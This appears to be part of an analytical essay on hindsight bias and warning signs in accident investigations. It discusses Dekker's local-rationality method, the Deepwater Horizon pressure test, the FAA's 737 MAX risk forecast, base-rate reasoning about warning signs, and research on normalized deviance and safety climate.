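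None of this refutes Vaughan, because her claim is about how people at NASA read the signs, not whether the signs existed. Her account fits Mulloy and most managers well, but not Boisjoly or the Marshall engineers who had objected to the joint in the 1970s. The Columbia board concedes that "not all engineers agreed" in the months before Challenger. There is good documentary evidence that people at NASA and its contractors understood a danger and others overruled them before the 1986 launch, but very little for the 2003 launch.

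## Dekker's method of investigation, applied to Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX

Vaughan could follow NASA's decisions over years because engineers wrote so much down. Other accidents leave only a cockpit recording and some instrument readings, and investigators have to work out from these what people were thinking. Sidney Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argues that investigators tend to reconstruct events by working backward from the crash.

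Dekker's main example is an American Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The Colombian accident report traced a series of errors to haste. It cited the captain's request to "keep the speed up in the descent" and, ten minutes later, a four-second exchange in which the pilots accepted a more direct runway. Dekker objects that the investigators picked such remarks out of more than half an hour of flying and skipped what happened in between. The flight had left almost two hours late, so "hurry" connected the late departure to the crash. Once the investigators had that theme, they looked for remarks that fit it.

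The example is less one-sided than Dekker makes it. The first officer said "we'll have to scramble to get down" as he accepted the runway, so the hurry at that moment was real. But hurried remarks can't show that hurry caused the errors, because crews presumably also rush on many flights that land safely.

Investigators also work back from the crash and mark each point where somebody could have prevented it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX has a typical list. The Lion Air plane that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 had a badly calibrated sensor, and the committee counts at least three missed opportunities to catch the error: at the repair shop, when mechanics installed the sensor, and in the cockpit, where an alert that would have revealed the fault did not work. Dekker accepts that such lists can help prevent the next accident, but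 the people involved did not know they were missing a chance to prevent this one.

To explain why people failed to avoid an accident, investigators often cite broken rules or overlooked data. After the Cali crash, Boeing listed all the cockpit displays that would have shown the plane turning toward the mountains. Dekker distinguishes *available* data, which were physically present somewhere, from *observable* data, which people could notice while doing other tasks and expecting something else. Broken rules explain even less, in his view, because practice nearly always differs from the written procedure, even when nothing goes wrong.

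In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, whose first version also appeared in 2002, Dekker adds that labels such as "complacency" make an explanation look finished when it has barely begun. He describes a VIP jet that pitched violently during a descent, killing seven passengers who were not strapped in. The authorities charged the pilots, who had ignored a warning light. But the light had been on for four months, no checklist covered it, and no manual gave the remedy, which was to slow to below 260 knots. A crew that had repeatedly flown safely with the light on had little reason to think it meant something new.

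### Local rationality and the five steps

Dekker's alternative starts from local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them at the time. He traces this principle to Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning. The investigator has to find out how the situation looked to the people involved, and Dekker's paper sets out five steps for doing so.

1. Write down the sequence of events in the language of the people who did the work. A pilot "selects a mode" or "asks for a heading." Nobody "loses situation awareness" yet.
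2. Divide a long sequence into episodes, and say openly where the story begins, since any starting point is a choice.
3. For each episode, work out what the machine was doing and what its displays showed.
4. Work out which of those data people noticed, from what they were trying to do, what they knew and where they were looking. Look for goals that conflicted, such as arriving on time and taking another turn to check the approach.
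5. Only then describe the events in psychological terms, and link each term to the evidence for it.

The order matters because it lets a reader check the result. Someone who doubts that a crew was fixated on one display can trace that conclusion back through the steps to the recording. Dekker admits that the finished account is still "a fictional story, an approximation," which new evidence may overturn.

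The principle of local rationality is harder to test. Dekker calls it one of the most important empirical findings in his field, but he also says that what people do *has to* make sense to them or they would not do it. If it has to be true, no accident could count against it. The Field Guide tells investigators to keep pushing on people's mistakes "until they make sense," and an investigator who follows that instruction will always succeed. So local rationality works better as a rule for conducting an inquiry than as a finding. More specific claims can turn out to be false, such as the claim that a pilot was looking at a particular display.

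Dekker also infers too easily that an action was reasonable because it made sense to the person who took it. A gambler's bet makes sense to him if he thinks a number is due, but that belief is a bad reason to bet.

Dekker's own examples contain another difficulty. In October 1999, a commuter train at Ladbroke Grove in London passed signal 109 at red and hit another train head-on. Dekker defends the driver by pointing out that other drivers had passed the signal at red and that their union had complained about how hard it was to see. He also describes a Boeing 747 that tried to take off from a closed runway in a typhoon. Pilots had warned for years that the lights and markings there were "setting a trap for a dark and stormy night."

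Those complaints are warning signs, and Dekker, like anyone else, found them by looking back from an accident. He doesn't say how many other signals or runways drew similar complaints, or what else the railway and airport managers had to deal with that year. His principle should cover managers as much as drivers, but in these examples he applies it mainly to people at what he calls the "sharp end," in direct contact with the hazard. The complaints are good evidence that the danger was known, since people made them before the accidents, but a manager could have had trouble telling them apart from the other complaints he received.

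### Drift into failure

The Field Guide briefly mentions organizations that drift into failure by repeating acts that seem harmless. Dekker made this the subject of a later book, *Drift into Failure* (2011). An organization that is short of time or money makes a small change in how it works. Nothing bad happens, so the change becomes normal, and the organization then makes another small change from there. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 after a large screw in its tail wore out. Over the years, the airline had extended the time between greasings of the screw from a few hundred flight hours to about 2,550, and the regulator had accepted the longer intervals.

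Drift resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, but it can happen without the organization seeing any anomaly. NASA's engineers saw burned seals and had to explain them. People at Alaska Airlines had no damaged part to look at, so each extension could pass as ordinary planning.

Critics can object that the idea fits any organization examined after an accident, and Dekker's own argument about rules supports them. If practice differs from written procedure almost everywhere, an investigator can find a history of small departures in almost any organization. A successful company that made as many small changes would probably describe them as gains in efficiency. An investigator who picks out the departures that lead to the crash is doing what Dekker criticized the Cali investigators for, but over years instead of minutes.

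The objection is weaker when someone can name the quantity that is drifting and say how far it can safely change. Anyone at Alaska Airlines could have plotted the greasing interval before the crash and asked for tests to justify the next extension. When "drift" describes a company's culture in general, there is no comparable quantity to measure.

### The negative-pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

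BP hired Transocean's rig Deepwater Horizon to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On the evening of April 20, 2010, gas came up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. Less than two hours earlier, the men in charge on the rig had agreed that the well had passed a test for leaks. The presidential commission on the spill reconstructed the test in *Deep Water* (2011), and its chief counsel published a longer account the same year.

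Until then, the weight of the drilling mud had helped keep oil and gas out of the well. The crew was about to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, so they had to know whether the new cement at the bottom would hold by itself. In a negative-pressure test, workers put seawater in part of the well, close a rubber seal to keep out the weight of the mud above, let the pressure fall to zero and wait. If the cement holds, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows, but if the pressure rises again, fluid is probably entering the well.

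The crew tried to release the pressure in the drill pipe, which ran down into the well, but could not get it below 266 pounds per square inch. When they closed the pipe, the pressure jumped to 1,262. They noticed fluid leaking past the rubber seal, tightened the seal and tried again. This time the pressure fell to zero but then climbed to at least 773. They released the pressure once more, and it rose to 1,400.

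The BP supervisors, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe that also connected to the well below the seal. BP's permit application had said the test would use the kill line, which gave them a reason to switch. A little fluid came out and stopped, and nothing more flowed for 30 minutes, but the pressure on the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi.

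Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, reportedly said he had seen this before and called it a "bladder effect." According to this theory, the heavy mud above the rubber seal pressed down on it and squeezed the fluid below, causing the pressure in the drill pipe without a leak. The others accepted this, and at about 8 p.m. they decided that the well had passed.

Experts consulted by the chief counsel's team rejected the theory. Squeezing by the seal might have produced some pressure once, but letting out a little fluid should have relieved it for good. The theory also did not explain the zero reading on the kill line. Two open pipes connected to the same space should show nearly the same pressure, so zero in one and 1,400 in the other meant that something was wrong with the setup. A closed valve or a plug of thick fluid could have blocked the kill line, in which case the zero reading was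 not evidence about the cement. To read the test correctly, the crew needed to treat the returning pressure as a failure and stop until they could explain the difference between the pipes.

The crew could have applied that basic physics without knowing about the explosion, but Dekker's fourth step turns up several reasons why they did not. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for interpreting the test, and regulations did not require one. BP had judged the cement job a success that morning. The leak past the seal had just been a real, harmless cause of a strange reading, so another harmless cause was easier to believe. And the kill line, the pipe named in the permit, showed the result they had been hoping for.

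Kaluza apparently believed the bladder effect explanation. He was still defending it in an email days after the blowout, when doing so could only hurt him. Anderson died in the explosion, and much of what is known about his reasoning comes from colleagues who had their own conduct to defend. Dekker raised this general problem in *Speaking for the Dead*, the epilogue to a later edition of the Field Guide, where he asks how far anyone can reconstruct the thinking of people who have died.

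A colleague testified after the disaster that Wyman Wheeler, another Transocean supervisor, was convinced before his shift ended that something was wrong. By then, any doubt would have seemed more important than it had at the time. If the testimony is accurate, at least one person on the rig read the pressure better than those who made the decision.

### The FAA's forecast of further crashes

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, as happened on the Lion Air flight that crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. According to FlightGlobal, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on November 7, 2018, reminding pilots how to respond if the plane began to push its nose down without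 a command.

On December 3, FAA staff completed a statistical estimate of the remaining risk. According to the House Transportation Committee, they expected more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing did not fix MCAS. A review board at the FAA's Seattle office considered the estimate on December 11. The agency expected a fix by July 2019 and let the planes fly in the meantime. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The grounding followed on March 13, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

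Sources disagree about whether the forecast took the directive into account. Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) describes it as the risk "without the agency's intervention." The House committee says the crashes would happen even with the directive in force. The committee is probably right, because AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the analysts assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react within 10 seconds. That assumption only makes sense if the forecast included the directive.

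This weakens the FAA's main defense. Good Morning America reported that Steve Dickson, who took over the agency after the accidents, admitted that the forecast showed an unacceptable risk but pointed to the directive. If the forecast already allowed for the directive, the directive was no reason to discount the risk it showed. At most, the directive could justify flying for a limited time until the fix arrived.

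The FAA's forecast implies about a 3 percent chance of another crash between December 3 and the end of July. The committee restates the forecast as one crash every two years, which makes a second crash by the summer sound quite likely, but that rate applies to the eventual fleet of 4,800 planes that the analysts assumed. Only about 240 were in service when the Lion Air plane crashed. If all 4,800 flew for 30 years at equal risk, 15 crashes would work out to one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. The planes in service that winter flew roughly 90 such years between December 3 and the Ethiopian crash, so the chance of a crash in that period was about 1 percent. Both percentages could be twice as high if the 30 years include the time it would take to build the fleet.

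Hindsight can also distort how people read a written forecast. People who know about the Ethiopian crash are likely to treat "15 crashes" as a prediction of it, even though the FAA's figures implied that a crash so soon was unlikely. The number was still alarming because, at 3,000 flight hours per plane each year, it comes to about 35 crashes per billion hours from one defect. In the hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, cites the usual standard of one in a billion. An FAA official could have made that comparison in December, without knowing about the March crash.

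The low near-term risk also depended heavily on the assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would react in time. If one crew in ten had failed to, the chance of another crash before the end of July would have been about one in four. If half had failed, a crash would have been more likely than not. DeFazio noted at the hearing that crews had saved the plane in only one of the two known cases before the forecast. The comparison is a little unfair, because neither crew had seen the directive, but those two cases should have made the analysts ask what the assumption was based on.

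Boeing had better evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance expects pilots to react to this kind of failure in about four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no record that it told the FAA, so the analysts in Seattle could not have used the result.

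The officials' reasoning is easy to reconstruct in outline. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that the cockpit design relied on "pilot intervention and action." To someone who thinks of the pilot as part of the safety system, a directive reminding pilots what to do looks like a fix. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* also reports the Transportation Department inspector general's finding that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

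Other explanations hold up less well. Dickson told the hearing that the agency "really didn't know what the root cause" was when it made the forecast. In written answers afterward, he said the FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive. Dekker's method is useful here because it tests a general claim of uncertainty against what people knew on a particular date.

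On December 17, Boeing gave the FAA a review of how it had developed MCAS. The company had not redone its failure analysis after making the software more powerful, and it had assumed that repeated activation would be no worse than a single activation. For each gap, Boeing concluded that it had broken no rule, and a draft FAA review in February also found no violations. Dekker warns investigators not to condemn people by checking their actions against the rules. Boeing and the FAA made the reverse mistake by using the rules to clear the design, since a design can meet every rule and still be dangerous.

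It is unclear how far up the agency the forecast went. Bahrami said he did not know its details, and in February 2019 he called the Lion Air crash a "one-off" in a briefing to Congress. The FAA would not tell the committee which officials had known about it. According to HSToday, the inspector general later recommended that the agency document how it makes decisions such as whether to ground a fleet. Without such a record, nobody can complete Dekker's fourth step for the people who let the MAX keep flying.

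The evidence was still confusing in March. In *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, Phelps quotes the inspector general's finding that the first data from Ethiopia lacked detail and that some information pointed away from MCAS. That helps explain the three days between the second crash and the grounding, but not the preceding three months.

### Hopkins's organizational explanation

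Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books about many industrial disasters, agrees with Dekker that "human error" explains little. In *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), he too tries to understand how things looked to the people on Deepwater Horizon. But he gives more weight to what BP's managers could have arranged differently, and he is much more willing to say they were wrong.

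Hopkins argues that the crew treated the pressure test as a way to confirm that the well was sound, when they should have assumed it was unsafe until the test showed otherwise. He attributes this partly to BP's reliance on several barriers, which were meant to prevent a disaster if one failed. People took less care with each barrier because they trusted the others. Engineers were less careful about testing the cement because the job appeared to have succeeded, and the men on the rig expected the pressure test to succeed too.

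Hopkins then asks why nobody with more expertise stepped in. BP's engineers answered to managers with budgets and schedules to meet, rather than to a central engineering department strong enough to overrule those managers. BP rewarded fast drilling and measured safety largely by injuries to workers. On the day of the blowout, four BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig, in part to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. They walked in while the crew was trying to make sense of the test, then moved on. Hopkins notes that they took an interest in hazards such as slips and falls but did not ask what the test had shown.

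Dekker could reply that some of this is labeling, since Hopkins lists confirmation bias and groupthink among the reasons for the misreading. The Field Guide warns that big psychological terms can give "the illusion of understanding." The crew repeated the test several times, which is not what people usually mean by accepting the first welcome answer. But they stopped as soon as one pipe gave the result they wanted, so "confirmation bias" does describe some of what they did.

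The best part of Hopkins's case rests on criticism of BP published before the blowout, so knowledge of the blowout cannot have influenced it. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Two years later, an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker told BP that it had wrongly treated low injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Hopkins made the same criticism in *Failure to Learn* (2008). BP could still have believed that a lesson about refineries did not apply to drilling, and no one could have predicted from either text which rig or refinery would have the next major accident.

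Boeing's records from before the first crash support the same kind of explanation. According to the House Transportation Committee, one of the company's design objectives was that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. In 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably. Managers turned down at least one safety feature partly because it might have led to a training requirement. In 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked an airline out of giving its pilots simulator training.

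These papers show that Boeing wanted to keep its customers' training costs down, as every manufacturer does, but they don't show that its managers knew the plane was dangerous. The 2012 simulator test makes the case against Boeing much stronger, because it gave the company a specific reason to doubt that untrained pilots would react in time. But the chief engineer of the MAX program told the committee that he first heard of the test in 2020.

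### Which signs were unseen, ambiguous or overruled

Sorting these signs into the three categories from the Columbia case shows that the answer can depend on whose knowledge is at issue.

| Warning sign | What people made of it beforehand | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Badly calibrated sensor on the Lion Air plane | The repair shop and the mechanics did not notice it | Unseen |
| Displays showing the turn near Cali | The pilots apparently did not take them in at first | Unseen |
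| Warning light on the VIP jet | The pilots took it for a false alarm | Ambiguous |
| Longer greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines | The airline and the regulator thought them safe | Ambiguous |
| Pressure of 1,400 in the drill pipe | The crew accepted a harmless explanation | Ambiguous |
| Baker panel's criticism of BP | BP could read it as advice about refineries | Ambiguous |
| Boeing's 2012 simulator test | Boeing recorded it and assumed that pilots would react faster | Overruled at Boeing, unseen at the FAA |
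| Complaints about signal 109 and the closed runway | The authorities left the hazards in place | Overruled |
| FAA forecast of December 2018 | The FAA let the planes fly until a fix was ready | Overruled |

"Ambiguous" describes how the people involved read a sign, and does not mean their reading was defensible. The drill pipe pressure, for example, would have been clear to the experts the chief counsel's team consulted.

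The FAA forecast is closer to a clear case of an overruled warning than anything in the foam record. FAA staff put the danger in writing, and the agency let the 737 MAX keep flying. However, no published document shows that the analysts asked for a grounding. They had put a number on the danger, which Thiokol's engineers could not do when they opposed Challenger's launch, but they may not have concluded that the plane should be grounded.

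### Whether explaining a decision excuses it

Like talk of weak signals, Dekker's method can seem to excuse people who ignored known hazards. In the Field Guide, he answers that his approach does not deny error: "People screw up the whole time." He declines to judge them because judging them does not explain why they erred, and the next crew will face the same conditions. In *Trade Indignation for Explanation*, a chapter in a later edition, he adds that anger makes investigators go back to saying what people should have done.

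This is a good answer for finding causes. In experiments on blame, a bad outcome easily changes people's view of a decision, so it makes sense to establish what happened before deciding who was at fault. Explaining a decision also leaves open whether anyone is to blame for it. One can understand why FAA officials trusted pilots to cope and still think the officials should have demanded evidence that 99 crews out of 100 would.

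Besides postponing judgment, Dekker writes that recommendations should "hardly ever" concern individual practitioners, since their errors point to problems that anyone in the job might have had. This advice suits a pilot with seconds to respond and no procedure for the warning light much better than it suits the FAA. FAA officials had more than three months between the forecast and the second crash, and their job was to decide whether the plane was safe enough to fly. Limited attention is a weaker defense when people have time to ask for help and an obligation to check.

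Dekker is right, however, about who tends to get blamed. After Deepwater Horizon, prosecutors charged only two people over the deaths, Kaluza and Vidrine, and later dropped the manslaughter charges. After the 737 MAX crashes, they charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. None of the three had set BP's drilling targets or Boeing's policy on simulator training.

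## How often the same signs appear without an accident

The three inquiries describe organizations in a hurry. BP was trying to finish a well, Boeing to keep up with a rival, and NASA to meet a launch schedule. This pattern isn't enough to establish hurry as a warning sign of disaster, because inquiries open only after something has gone wrong. A drilling company that was just as rushed but had an uneventful year would not be investigated, so the inquiries don't show how often hurry occurs without a disaster.

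Social scientists call this *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing cases because of how they ended and then looking for what they have in common. This method finds common features as well as dangerous ones. All three organizations also had payroll departments, which nobody blames because everyone knows that safe companies have them too. But few readers of an accident report know how many safe companies are behind schedule, short of money or slow to answer memos.

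### What finding a sign is worth

The *base rate* is how often accidents occur in a class of organizations, regardless of which warning signs are present. The table below uses invented numbers for 10,000 company-years, where a company-year is one company observed for one year. Accidents happen in 1 percent of these years. A warning sign, such as a backlog of inspections, is present in 90 percent of the years with an accident and 60 percent of the years without one.

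| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 90 | 5,940 | 6,030 |
| No backlog | 10 | 3,960 | 3,970 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a sign appears before accidents than in comparable periods without one. Here it is 90 percent divided by 60 percent, or 1.5. The *positive predictive value* is the share of cases showing the sign in which an accident follows. Here it is 90 out of 6,030, or about 1.5 percent, which means that 66 companies had a backlog without an accident for every one that had both. The two figures look alike only because the base rate is 1 percent. An inspector who finds the backlog should therefore raise her estimate of an accident that year from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent.

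An accident inquiry looks only at cases that ended in an accident, so it can't show how often the same signs appear without one. Suppose a backlog came before 90 of 100 accidents. It would look like a strong warning sign to the inquiry, but if 90 percent of accident-free years also had a backlog, it would give no information about whether an accident was likely.

Odds are easier to work with when there are several signs. The odds of an accident start at 1 to 99, and each sign multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. Five signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each multiply the odds by about 7.6, which raises the probability of an accident from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

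That calculation assumes the signs are independent, meaning that having one doesn't make the others more likely, either among companies that have accidents or among those that don't. But the signs on an investigator's list are often related. A single decision to cut the maintenance budget, for example, may lead to overdue inspections, tired staff and a broken alarm. If all five signs always appeared together, finding five would be no stronger evidence than finding one, and the risk would stay at 1.5 percent. If each sign after the first had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, because it added little to what the first had shown, the risk would be about 2.2 percent.

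Weak signs can still help an inspector decide where to look. If the five signs were independent, about 830 of the 10,000 company-years would show all of them, and 59 of the 100 accidents would be in that group. An inspector who can visit only one company in twelve should start there. She should not shut them all down, because about 770 of the 830 would have no accident. For a single sign to make an accident more likely than not, its likelihood ratio would have to be above 99, so a sign that precedes 90 percent of accidents would have to appear in fewer than 1 percent of the quiet years.

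In this example, the absence of a backlog is more informative than its presence. Only 10 of the 3,970 company-years without a backlog ended in an accident, a quarter of the base rate. The best argument for studying accidents alone is that if nearly every accident involved some condition, removing it might prevent most of them. But this argument still depends on the second column. If 90 percent of the accident-free years had a backlog too, companies without one would face the ordinary risk of 1 percent.

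Engineers can sometimes judge how dangerous a warning sign is without counting the cases where it appeared and no accident followed. They could do this with the space shuttle's foam once they knew how it could open a hole in a wing. But schedule pressure or a weak safety office affects an accident through so many steps and people's decisions that nobody can work out the danger from physics. The accident-free cases therefore matter much more for judging signs like these.

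### Filling in the second column

Researchers could look for the sign in the 100 accidents and in a random sample of a few hundred comparable quiet years, rather than in all 9,900. Medical researchers call this a case-control study. It gives the likelihood ratio but not the positive predictive value, which also requires the base rate. NASA already had records of a comparison group of this kind, the shuttle flights without O-ring damage, but people left those flights out of the discussion on the eve of the Challenger launch.

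The search has to be equally thorough in both groups, and it usually isn't. After an accident, investigators with legal powers read years of email. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 percent of all companies have a backlog and that it has nothing to do with accidents. Investigators find every backlog, while routine audits find half of them. The backlog would then appear in 60 percent of the accident cases and 30 percent of the others, so it would seem to have a likelihood ratio of 2. The Columbia board nearly made a similar mistake about foam losses, because NASA had photographed the ramp on Columbia's flights more often than on Discovery's.

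Comparing cases with and without accidents can also make a good warning sign look useless, because a case where people noticed the sign and prevented the accident is counted as one where the sign appeared without an accident. Researchers therefore also have to record what people did about each sign, which is harder to find in a file than the sign itself.

### Thirty-three papers on normalized deviance

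Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance has spread from NASA to many other industries, which makes it a good sign to check. For *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases and found 33 papers that applied the idea to dangerous work, excluding those that discussed only the shuttle disasters. Fourteen of the papers cover healthcare, and the rest cover work such as oil and gas, rail, aviation and firefighting.

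According to the review's summaries of the evidence, none of the 33 papers compares organizations that had accidents with similar ones that did not. Thirteen are conceptual articles. About as many start from accidents or failures. These include case studies of the Ocean Ranger oil rig disaster and a failed British drug trial, an analysis of 34 malpractice claims over heart complications during surgery, and an investigation of 54 accidents in the food industry. They may describe the accidents well, but they don't show how often the same signs appear when no accident follows.

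A few papers look at ordinary work. In one, researchers watched and interviewed train drivers and learned that on some journeys the drivers meet cautionary signals the whole way, so they have come to discount them. Most of those journeys presumably end safely. According to Sedlar and colleagues' summary of an article on the oil and gas industry, shortcuts rarely lead to serious process-safety problems. If so, normalized deviance is very common without an accident, and finding some at a refinery should raise an inspector's estimate of the risk only a little.

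One study the review describes comes closer to a sign NASA could have tracked before an accident. Dillon, Tinsley and two coauthors charted the anomalies NASA reported on its shuttle missions and found that the number had been declining before both disasters. They think NASA had got used to many of the anomalies and stopped reporting them. But engineers will also report fewer anomalies if they are fixing a machine's faults. Someone looking at the chart in 2002 would have had to find out which anomalies had disappeared from the reports, and why.

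Sedlar and colleagues combine the 33 papers into a model of how deviance spreads, which includes production pressure, leadership and a lack of bad consequences. They call the model "preliminary and untested" and say that most of the papers present no new data. The review was part of a doctoral project, and a University of Aberdeen description of what appears to be the same project lists a later analysis of real-world incidents, meant to validate the model. Analyzing incidents can test whether the model describes how things go wrong, but it can't measure how often the same pattern ends harmlessly.

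Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the review found "consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined." They take this to suggest that the dynamics are structural in any organization that manages risk under competitive pressure. They may be right, but if every such organization has these dynamics, they appear as often without accidents as before them, so their likelihood ratio is 1.

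Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, establish how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure." They chose disasters because the records are so good, and they point out that intact organizations withhold such records. That is a fair excuse, but it leaves unknown how often the same signs appear without an accident. A better defense would be that organizations differ in how far they drift, so a measure of drift could tell them apart even if they all drift somewhat. That would require a scale that works before the accident.

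### Surveys taken before the injuries

Industrial psychologists have spent decades studying *safety climate*, which means employees' perceptions of the safety policies, procedures and practices where they work. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. It is a candidate for a *leading indicator*, a measure recorded before any accident and meant to show that risk is rising. Cooper and Phillips wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) that people expected climate surveys to give early warning of a failing safety system, but that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find evidence of a link with safety performance.

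*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of factors associated with accidents and safe behavior at work, from personality to leadership. Of these factors, a group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Studies like these generally include workers or workplaces that had no accident as well as those that did, a big advantage over accident inquiries.

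Most of the 90 studies measured everything at about the same time, and only about ten followed people or groups over a period. In many of the 90, including the one with the largest sample, more than 16,000 Australian employees, the same workers rated their workplace and reported their own injuries. A worker who hurt his back last month may rate his employer's safety lower because of it, so an association between ratings and injuries in such a study does not show that a survey could have predicted the injuries.

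In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) sorted studies by whether the safety climate survey or the injuries came first, and excluded any in which the two might have overlapped. A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries.

| Measured first | Measured later | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's safety climate | Injuries in the group | 11, with 448 groups | −0.24 |
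| Injuries in a group | The group's safety climate | 10, with 251 groups | −0.29 |
| A worker's injuries | That worker's view of the climate | 32, with 16,011 workers | −0.16 |

Only one study had asked individual workers about the climate and then counted their injuries. It found a correlation of −0.28 among 49 people.

Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries predict a group's safety climate slightly better than climate predicts injuries, but they admit that the difference is very small. It is probably too small to mean anything, since the margins of error overlap almost entirely. A 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke, which they discuss, found the opposite. The correlation was −0.33 when climate was surveyed before the injuries and −0.22 when it was surveyed afterward, although Clarke mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups.

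Injuries predict climate, possibly because they lower workers' opinion of their employer. If so, a survey taken after an explosion will tend to find a poor climate, even if the same survey would have found an ordinary one a month earlier. The workers may have learned something true about the company, as Hedden would say, or hindsight may have changed how they remember it. Either way, investigators can't use a survey taken after the accident in place of one taken before it.

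If climate and injuries both followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.24 would mean that about 58 of every 100 groups with a worse-than-average climate would have more injuries than average, compared with 42 of every 100 groups with a better one. A worse-than-average climate would also raise a group's chance of being among the worst 1 percent for injuries from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent, the same increase as in the invented example. These figures are rough, because real injury counts do not follow a bell curve and many groups have no injuries at all, but they suggest that the weak sign in the example was not unrealistically weak.

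The forecasts also cover only a short period. Studies that surveyed climate before counting injuries counted them over nine months on average, and the longer they counted, the weaker the association became. Beus and colleagues suggest that over a longer period the climate may change, or the workplace may go through a merger or get new equipment. They estimate that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the workplace, so in some places a good climate may not predict fewer injuries.

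Employees' ratings of their managers' commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, fairly consistently across ten samples. Better ratings of safety procedures and of communication about safety were followed by more injuries, but those results come from only four samples with 96 groups, and chance could easily explain them. Still, an inspector who gives a company credit for its well-written procedures is relying on a measure with little evidence that it predicts fewer injuries.

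Some climate questionnaires also ask how dangerous the job is. Roofers get hurt more often than clerks whatever their managers do, so a survey with this question can seem to detect bad management when it has only detected a dangerous trade. Beus and colleagues found that, among studies where the injuries came before the survey, those with off-topic questions, most often about job danger, tended to show stronger associations between climate and injuries. Studies that surveyed climate first mostly avoided off-topic questions, which is a reason to trust them more.

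A safety climate survey may not be worth the trouble even if it predicts injuries well. A warehouse with many injuries last year probably has a poor safety climate now and will probably have many injuries next year, so the inspector can skip the survey unless it predicts next year's injuries better than last year's count does. The correlations that Beus and colleagues pooled do not show whether it does, because each one relates climate to injuries without taking earlier injuries into account.

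Injury counts are also unreliable. A US government audit cited by Beus and colleagues suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. This fear is part of a bad safety climate. If it is strongest where the climate is worst, those workplaces' records will look better than they should, and the real association between climate and injuries will be stronger than the studies found.

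### Whether injuries say anything about explosions

All of this evidence concerns events such as cuts, falls and broken bones. People who work on safety disagree about whether it also applies to a blowout or a reactor accident.

There is a reasonable case that minor injuries can warn of severe accidents. Beus and colleagues write that a pattern of minor injuries often comes before more severe ones. Managers who ignore a broken handrail may also ignore a leaking valve, and workers who get into trouble for reporting a fall will probably keep quiet about a strange pressure reading. If managers' commitment to safety is what matters, it should affect large and small accidents alike.

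One argument against using injury rates to judge the risk of a disaster is that different precautions prevent minor injuries and major accidents. Gloves and handrails don't keep the cement at the bottom of a well from failing. A company can reduce slips and falls while neglecting equipment that could explode. The usual examples are Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, where BP had taken low injury rates as a sign of safety.

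These two BP accidents show that a low injury rate is not enough to make a site safe. But they were also chosen because they ended in disaster, so we cannot use them to work out whether sites with low rates explode as often as sites with high ones. Many other rigs may have had low injury rates and no blowout, as we would expect if a low rate does indicate lower risk.

In the forward studies, the correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.08 when researchers counted only injuries serious enough for US employers to have to report, compared with −0.24 when they included minor ones. That would fit the view that climate surveys are worse at predicting more serious harm. But the lower figure comes from two samples with 50 groups between them, and the difference could be due to chance. Reportable injuries also include any that need more than first aid, so they can be much less serious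 than those from an explosion. Some of the studies that Christian and colleagues collected were from offshore platforms, the chemical industry and a nuclear power plant, but even there researchers asked about workers' accidents, injuries and safe behavior, not about the condition of the reactor.

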